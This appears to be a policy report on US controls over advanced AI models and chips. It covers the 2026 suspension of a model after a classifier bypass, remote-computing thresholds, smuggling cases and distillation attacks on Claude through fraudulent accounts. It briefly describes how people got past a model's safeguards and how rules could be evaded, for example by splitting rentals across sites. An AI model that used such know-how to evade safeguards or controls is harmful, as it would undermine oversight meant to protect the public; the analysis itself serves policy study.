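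A government that adopts the capability test has to apply it to everyone, though, and the US government's position is weakest here because it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Commerce could reply that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same gap in GPT-5.5's, because Fable 5 has a much more powerful model behind it. That is a fair reason to treat Fable 5 differently, but Commerce did not publish it or any other standard.

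Without a standard, it is also impossible to rule out a political motive. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. In September Lutnick explained his restored trust in the company by saying "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He may have meant only that Anthropic had repaired its safeguards. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a kinder explanation, that officials had a safety concern and used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available. This would explain why the order cut off allied governments and some of the engineers who might have fixed the problem, but did not prohibit an American criminal from using the model.

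### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to set out a gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and to help choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

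The order also directs the US cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An American water utility can therefore get federal help with access that the foreign utility in the earlier example cannot. However, the order gives nobody an enforceable right.

The order does not promise developers protection from licensing, though one clause can read that way. The clause states that nothing in its section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes a striking tension between this and the June letter. The legal conflict is smaller than it looks, because the clause limits only its own section and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including export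 control.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, among others. The company complied because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release, which it expected within weeks.

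A staged release disrupts recipients much less than a recall. Nobody had yet built a product or a hospital's defences on GPT-5.6, so the delay didn't remove anything customers were already using. This is a good reason to test before release for someone who cares mainly about continuity. But everyone not on the list has to wait, and OpenAI's foreign customers had no published criteria for getting on it.

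The process was also not entirely voluntary after 12 June. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

### The terms on which the models returned

Anthropic got the suspension lifted by retraining its classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report and by making commitments to the government. Spencer Fane lists three that Lutnick recorded in his letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

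Anthropic described its side in more detail. Before broadly releasing any model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and its technical staff will work alongside them. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes. It will show the government its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised to provide computing power for joint research and to work on a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

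Much of this would probably make a second emergency less likely, because officials who have tested a model themselves depend less on a rival company's report. But Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". The exact terms of the commitments are not public, so a foreign bank could lose access because Anthropic broke terms the bank has never been allowed to read. According to Spencer Fane, which is not neutral because it had represented Legion, Lutnick set no criteria for bringing back the requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

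### What a guarantee of continuity would have required

Only a guarantee that bound the US government could have kept the service running, because Anthropic was willing to continue it but could not lawfully do so. Private contracts can only divide the losses from a suspension. Spencer Fane sensibly advises customers to negotiate for prompt warning of government action, lower fees during a suspension and help in moving to another model, but these terms would not have kept Fable 5 online.

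Longer notice would have helped most. Ninety minutes on a Friday evening was not enough for Anthropic to build a nationality check, let alone for a hospital to change suppliers. Security officials can object that a warning gives attackers time to use the model before access ends. That risk is a reason to warn the developer privately and customers later, and to allow a shorter notice period when officials have evidence of an attack under way, though nobody has claimed that there was one in June.

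The government would also have had to give reasons, at least to the company. Anthropic could not fix a weakness, or show that it was trivial, until it knew what officials had seen. Officials could have shared the evidence confidentially, without revealing the bypass to the public. Customers need less detail, but a foreign utility would want to know whether the problem lay in the model or in its own conduct, since it can only change its own conduct.

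A duty to choose the narrowest adequate measure would probably have changed the outcome more than anything except notice. Commerce could have let the approved American organisations use Mythos 5 from the start, as it did two weeks later. Fable 5 was already sending blocked requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic might have sent all security questions there until the new classifier was ready, without affecting anyone else's work. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have used its temporary category for newly controlled items to publish a technical threshold that applied to every developer. This would have taken longer than sending a letter, but it would have answered the charge that Commerce had singled out one company.

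Finally, someone outside the Commerce Department would have had to review the order quickly. Ordinary litigation is too slow for a suspension this short. Legion went to court on the eleventh day, and the controls ended a week later, before any judge had ruled. An emergency order could lapse after a few days unless an independent reviewer with security clearance confirmed it. Commerce could still have acted on the Friday night, but it would have had to produce its evidence the following week. War on the Rocks identifies much the same gap, the lack of a trusted process to evaluate the claim and set a proportionate remedy. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a transparent and fair statute "grounded in technical facts".

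## How do US export controls set conditions on chips and remote computing?

The June 2026 order reached Anthropic as a private letter, but the US government publishes its terms for chips, so buyers can read them before applying. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, has tightened these terms in stages since October 2022. Some of its rules depend on a chip's destination, while others, called end-use controls, depend on how the chip will be used, regardless of country.

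### Country tiers and their abandonment

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions that depended on where the buyer was based. Hogan Lovells lists 18 favoured places, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. For certain deals, a buyer in one of these places had to certify that it would not pass on the chips or rent out their computing power outside the group.

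Most other countries had quotas, with separate arrangements for approved data centres and small orders. A customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules) a year without a licence. The White House described this as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. A hospital group in Brazil that wanted 1,000 chips could have seen from the published rule that it only needed to file some paperwork. This was closer to an access guarantee than anything the United States has offered since, although it did not require any company to sell.

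Governments outside the favoured group disagreed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from industry and American partners and allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The rule then remained in the regulations for 18 months, and companies struggled to tell which older requirements still applied. One requirement, from 2023, covered exports for companies headquartered in Macau or in 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran ("restricted companies"). According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied, even to their subsidiaries elsewhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing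 Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) adds that genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice.

### Terms for selling chips to China

In January 2026 the United States also eased its restrictions on selling some advanced chips to China itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* puts the limits at a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, only just qualifies, and Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, does not.

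The exporter must satisfy BIS on several points, which the text in the Federal Register and the summary by BIS set out:

- American customers have enough of the chip, and making more for China will not use factory capacity needed for them;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau do not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer has adequate security and checks its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips remotely;
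- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance;
- no other end-use or end-user control forbids the sale.

The first two conditions ration a scarce product in favour of the supplier's own country and do not address misuse. If American customers had received 200,000 H200s, Chinese customers could receive at most 100,000, however trustworthy they were. If American demand fell, a Chinese hospital's chances of a licence could fall too. A state that wanted a dependable supply would try hard to keep such conditions out of an access agreement.

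The condition on remote use is more relevant to diversion, because without it a Chinese data centre could buy chips as a civilian company and rent them to the army. The exporter was already asking BIS for permission, so BIS could simply attach conditions to it.

### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration made individual agreements with Gulf states. In May 2025, the same week that BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, the White House announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to align their security rules more closely with American ones, guard against diversion, and invest in US data centres. That November, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

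At about 54,000 TPP per chip, each authorisation comes to 1.9 billion TPP, or 70 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a small buyer in a year. An individual deal can therefore allow far more computing power than a general rule. But a government with less money to invest, or less to offer Washington, cannot expect the same terms, and has no way to learn from these deals what terms it would get.

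### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could apparently rent the best American chips, which they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is mainly a response to this trade.

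The government reasons that anyone who can use enough chips remotely can train and run models that help to design weapons, spy on computer networks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and it is hard to disagree on this point, because a model trained on rented chips is just as dangerous as one trained on chips its developer owns.

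The central requirement is an end-use control. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Being aware of a high probability that this is the case counts as knowing, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

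To find a chip's TPP, engineers multiply the operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore let restricted companies use up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so the maximum is 222 of those chips. Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72 chips, and four racks are enough to exceed the limit.

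This limit is low for a company that wants to build a frontier model, but it still allows serious work. If each H100 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, 757 of them would take nearly four months to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ calculations behind DeepSeek-V3. A model that needed 10²⁶ calculations would take more than ten years. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so a restricted company could also use a model to attack somebody while staying under the limit.

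The rule adds together the power that restricted companies receive at "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as one, even if the link is only digital. It also covers work that someone else does for a restricted company. Holland & Knight quote BIS as explaining that a licence may be necessary if the data centre's direct customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one.

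An older control can apply below the limit. BIS now reads the 2023 requirement as covering any data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power. The two tests together give these results for a data centre in, for example, Norway:

| Arrangement | TPP provided to restricted companies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company rents 757 of 10,000 H100s | 11.98 million | No |
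| Forty Chinese start-ups rent 20 H100s each from the same 10,000 | 12.67 million | Yes |
| Two linked sites, with 5,000 H100s each, both rent 400 to Chinese companies | 12.67 million | Yes |
| A Singaporean company uses 800 of 10,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese bank | 12.67 million | Yes |
| One Chinese company rents 300 of 400 H100s | 4.75 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 control |

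One weakness of the threshold is that it appears to count what a data centre provides to all its restricted customers combined, rather than what each customer receives. None of the 40 start-ups could train a frontier model on 20 chips, but together they trigger the rule. A single Chinese developer, however, could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of them crossing the limit. If the developer combined the chips to train a single model, the sites might count as linked, but each operator could easily be unaware of the other nine. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way it adds up sites as issues on which companies should comment to BIS.

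### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier usually knows which data centre it is selling to but not who rents the chips. To sell without a licence under the rule, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS wanted to catch companies that might otherwise escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

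If the data centre's operator cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Operators therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, since one that keeps its customer list secret may be unable to buy chips. But an honest operator can also lose its supply if a customer won't explain its complicated ownership structure.

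The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the checks cover ownership and control. A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese investor might therefore appear in the supplier's records without being a restricted company. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include whoever controls a company. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious data centre operator will probably turn such a start-up away.

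The obligations continue after delivery. A data centre that bought chips for local customers and later provides restricted companies with more than the permitted amount of computing needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Chips already installed can therefore become subject to a new requirement (National Law Review, 2026), and suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this. Building the chips into foreign equipment does not avoid the controls, because the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content does not apply.

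Many existing contracts do not require customers to provide this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises companies to identify the affected contracts and assess how much service and revenue they could lose. If a hospital rents computing from such a data centre, another customer's ownership could interrupt the supply of new chips to both customers.

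### Ninety days to get a licence

A data centre that was already providing large amounts of computing power to restricted companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive.

Ninety days is much longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June. But the operator must obtain the licence in that time, not just apply for it, and cannot control how fast BIS works. The legal position is also unclear. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, or define the "significant" computing power that requires one, though it seems to have meant the 12 million threshold.

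BIS made the transition harder by claiming that some of these arrangements had been illegal all along. The 2023 requirement covers exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in a restricted country, and BIS now says that this always included exports to a data centre where such a company was the main remote user. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims contestable. The 2023 wording can be read as BIS now reads it, but few readers would have understood it that way, especially since BIS had told the industry for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

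A company that accepts the invitation admits to a violation that a court might not recognise, while one that declines risks a penalty if BIS later prevails. Either way, an activity the government tolerated in May could turn out in November to have been forbidden since 2023. Such uncertainty is a poor basis for long-term investment, whatever one thinks of the trade with China.

### Five countries and the Emirates

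BIS now requires a licence based on destination alone for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. It judges applications case by case. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists among the considerations how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian university's application may therefore depend partly on how well Malaysian customs officers enforce those controls.

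Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report. The report lists the parties and their parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS learns where the chips went without approving each shipment. It chose not to offer the same arrangement to local buyers with a good record.

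As a result, a US cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips more easily than a Malaysian company can fill one next door. A Malaysian water utility that only wants to rent computing power may hardly notice, because it can rent from the American company at that company's prices. A government that wants chips under its own control, so that no foreign company can close its account, needs the extra licence. Security officials would probably say that this difference is intended, since an American parent company must answer to American law wherever its data centre is.

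The exemption covers only the destination requirement. An American company's data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence if it provides too much computing power to restricted companies, but its data centre in Virginia does not. National Law Review notes that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not cover computing power rented from there. This difference is odd because BIS said it feared what restricted companies might train, which does not depend on where the chips are, although American investigators can get records more easily in Virginia.

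Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the places that now require a licence, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary does not include the Emirates among the five countries. The exception is narrower than the one for those five countries, because having an American parent company does not seem to be enough to qualify. It suits the sort of agreement the Gulf states have made, in which Washington first decides which companies it trusts.

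BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system and bans on particular companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. There are no published criteria for adding countries to the list or removing them.

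The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that about a week before the BIS rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These records might help Malaysian applicants, since BIS considers the quality of local enforcement.

### A permitted purpose

The rule exempts only one use of rented chips by name, the "commercial recommender system", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. A restricted company can use unlimited computing power for such a system, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. A system containing a generative model, which produces new text or images, does not qualify,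 according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 of the 50,000 H100s in a Norwegian data centre to run a shoe recommender system, but would need a licence to use 800 of them to look for tumours in medical scans. BIS explains that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That may be right, but most medical uses do not pose that threat either, and BIS could have exempted some of them too.

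The exclusion resembles the permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no quantity test, and it would be hard to decide how many chips a retailer needs to recommend products. The retailer could use its chips for recommendations during the day and train a language model on them at night. The supplier's report would not show this unless someone at the data centre was checking.

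Permitted purposes are still useful because they let a recipient know whether its use is allowed without waiting for an official to decide. The exclusion for recommender systems suggests that drafters can write such a clause when the activity is narrow, easy to describe and commercially important. A clause for "medical research" would be broader and easier to abuse, but one for running a named, finished diagnostic model might be about as narrow as the recommender exclusion.

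### Model weights and foreign-designed chips

The Diffusion Rule had also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private, so the rule did not restrict weights that were already published. The November rule removed this licence requirement and a related rule covering weights produced abroad with American technology.

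The United States now has detailed export rules for the hardware used to make AI models but no special rule for the models themselves. A developer could send a copy of its best model to a partner in Brazil without the licence it would need to send the chips. This leaves friendly recipients freer to negotiate for model weights, but it gives them no assurance, because BIS could still tell a single developer by letter that it needs a licence, as it did in June. The November rule also gives BIS a new power to send such letters about data centre equipment.

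BIS loosened the terms on weights but tightened them on chips that foreign companies design. Instead of buying or renting American chips, a restricted company might design its own and have a factory outside China make them. The rule therefore leaves factories fewer ways to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled, and requires a licence for some chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. These requirements apply whether the chip is for civilian or military use. According to Holland & Knight, designers headquartered outside Taiwan and a group of favoured countries cannot count as authorised. Israel is outside the group, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

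### Judging the headquarters

The main threshold also depends on who the customer is and hardly at all on what the customer does. A Chinese-owned chain of clinics in Germany would count as a restricted company, but this rule would not stop a criminal group posing as a software company in Portugal from renting 10,000 H100s. Other laws might stop the group, but this one would give the data centre no reason to ask what the chips were for.

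The list of countries also makes the rule less precise. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Haiti, Lebanon and the Central African Republic alongside China and Russia, because the list comes from arms embargoes. The practical harm is probably small, since few companies from the first three countries will want 758 H100s, but a Haitian company that did would face the same requirement as a supplier to the Chinese army.

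The best defence of the headquarters test is that officials can apply it. A data centre can look up a company's parent in a register but usually cannot see what a customer's program does. A government can also give orders to a parent company, which can give orders to its subsidiary. If BIS believes that Beijing could direct any large Chinese company to hand over a model, the clinics' good intentions are not enough to justify access.

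Case-by-case review makes it possible to correct the result. The clinics can describe their work, and BIS can license it on conditions, such as limits on the number of chips or regular reports on how the clinics use them. How well this works will depend on decisions that BIS has yet to make. It will make them under a rule that it described, when announcing it, as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this description as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

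### Can the Commerce Department regulate a service?

BIS's authority covers exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. When a Chinese company rents an H100 in Norway, the chip stays there and the company receives only the results of a computation. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a BIS opinion from January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to BIS's rules.

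Before chips leave the country, BIS can ask the supplier what the buyer will do with them and refuse a licence if it objects to the planned use, as it has long done with machine tools that could be used to make missiles. On this view, BIS is controlling the goods, and the service they would be used to provide is only a reason for doing so. The argument is strong, and most of the November rule depends on it.

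Chips already abroad are a harder legal case. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)". This has some basis in its regulations, which define the term to include a change in end use. But under this reading, a Norwegian company that owns its chips outright and never dealt with the American exporter "transfers" them by accepting a new customer whose use is prohibited. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming power over a service provided by foreigners, and doubts that existing law clearly allows it.

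BIS's lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act supports the doubt. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Officials may have wanted the bill only to remove uncertainty, which is a common reason for legislation.

If a court struck out the part about installed chips, BIS could still refuse to send new ones to an operator that ignored its wishes. That threat may be enough to make operators comply, because a data centre that cannot replace its outdated chips will lose customers to one that can.

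### No right to a licence

Meeting the conditions in these rules does not give anyone a right to chips. An exporter can satisfy every requirement for selling H200s to China and still be refused, because the rule only requires officials to consider the application. A data centre that wants to keep a Chinese customer or a university in Brazil can also meet every condition and be refused. A refused applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary court review.

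Most countries are nevertheless freer to import chips than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. A company in Poland or India no longer has a quota, and does not need a licence merely because of where it is. But small buyers outside the favoured countries have lost the published amount that they could count on importing each year. They can now import without limit under the November rule until the Commerce Secretary adds their country to the list.

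The exemption for American companies may be no more secure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent remarks by President Trump about restricting the data centres that US companies run abroad, though what policy might follow is unclear. If he restricted them, the Malaysian utility that had chosen an American provider as the easier route could lose that option too.

Companies and governments can send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. They have to comply in the meantime.

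## How does diversion happen, and which safeguards can detect it?

The US rules on chips and remote computing rely on people applying for licences, and somebody who intends to break the rules won't apply. An excluded user can get AI capability in four main ways: buy chips from a lawful owner, rent computing power through an intermediary, copy a model's weights, or send a hosted model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers. Suppliers have a fair chance of noticing rental and mass questioning while they are happening. Resale has mostly been discovered long after the chips left, and a thief can copy weights in hours.

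### Resale of chips

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Others pass through server makers, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers. Every extra seller makes it harder to know where a chip ends up. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a later resale only if they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. These companies must still look into warning signs.

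US prosecutors brought the largest recent case in March 2026. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with smuggling at least $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that, according to the indictment, the group had replaced servers already sent to China with dummies bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that a co-founder of Super Micro pleaded not guilty.

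In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but prosecutors say an associate emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China. The charges concern servers shipped in 2023 and 2024, about two years before the arrest.

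Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people that August over the sale of 130 servers with B300 chips to Chinese customers. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". If the Taiwanese and Super Micro charges are proven, some of the people diverting chips worked for the companies that were supposed to check the buyers.

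The total amount of chip smuggling is uncertain because nobody can count the chips that investigators have missed, so the available figures are only rough guides. US officials say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*. Senator Mike Rounds's office refers to at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, but Rounds was promoting a bill against smuggling at the time. Experts cited by the New York Times thought smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips.

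### Rental through an intermediary

The best documented inquiry into rented computing power is about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that split off from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that may have served Chinese companies remotely. This arrangement was not necessarily illegal at the time, but it could have been if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of those companies.

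A US official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of the same investigation, reports that some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes and that officials worried somebody would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no firm evidence.

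MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, it visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges when they published this account in November 2026.

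Megaspeed says it complies fully with US export controls, and Nvidia has said it found no Chinese shareholders in Megaspeed and no evidence that chips went to China. Nvidia's assurance needs outside confirmation because Nvidia had a large customer to protect. By November 2026, Nvidia was also investigating national security concerns that news reports had raised about its own chief executive, including his reported ties to a Megaspeed executive.

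Other Chinese companies may have rented chips without needing to hide it. Senator Maria Cantwell, a critic of the department's enforcement, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Until the rule of November 2026, it was unclear at best whether such rentals were prohibited, so they do not show that any safeguard failed.

### Copied weights

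No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a developer might not notice or announce a theft. Weights can also leak through authorised recipients. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online.

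A developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy them in an hour and a half over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need 62 days at one megabit per second. That would give the developer time to spot the theft in logs of who read the files. The limit does not stop an employee from leaving with the weights on a disk, and it gets harder to enforce as the developer puts copies in more data centres to serve more customers.

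### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillation has legitimate uses, such as making cheaper versions of a company's own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using it to copy Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

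Those totals average only about 670 exchanges per account, or 11 a day if spread over two months, which would look normal for a programmer. Anthropic therefore had to link the accounts to each other, and says it did so using internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The requests also followed unusual patterns and concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding and using software tools. In one case, a single network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

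The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still in progress, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The accusation appears in a joint notice from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The same month, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude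 Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges in one operation to Alibaba, more than nine times the total it had reported in February for three companies combined.

No court appears to have tested these claims. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to requests for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* was published. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions. Anthropic called its rivals' gains "substantial" but could not measure them precisely. The security agencies go further, describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the published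 figures do not show how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

Anthropic responded with tools to detect coordinated accounts and stricter verification for educational, research and start-up accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The stricter checks also burden honest students and small companies.

### Counting the chips

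To find out whether a data centre has resold its chips, an inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there. BIS has records of what exporters shipped but not of what each site holds now, and it does not require most operators to keep inventories. Avellar and Grunewald, who support export controls, propose a central register of serial numbers and owners. Inspectors could then visit a site and compare a random sample of chips with the register.

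Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a site, 100 are missing, and inspectors look for 300 chosen at random. Each missing chip has a 3 percent chance of being among the 300, so the chance that the inspectors pick none of the missing ones is roughly:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspectors find at least one gap about 95 percent of the time. If only 10 chips are missing, the chance of picking none of them is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so the inspectors find a gap about 26 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of catching a loss that small, they would have to look for about 2,600 chips.

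Missing a theft of ten chips at one site may be tolerable, because ten H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, would need about 24 years to do the calculations used to train DeepSeek-V3. A smuggler who took ten chips from each of 100 such sites would have a thousand, but the same inspection at every site would expose about 26 of the thefts on average.

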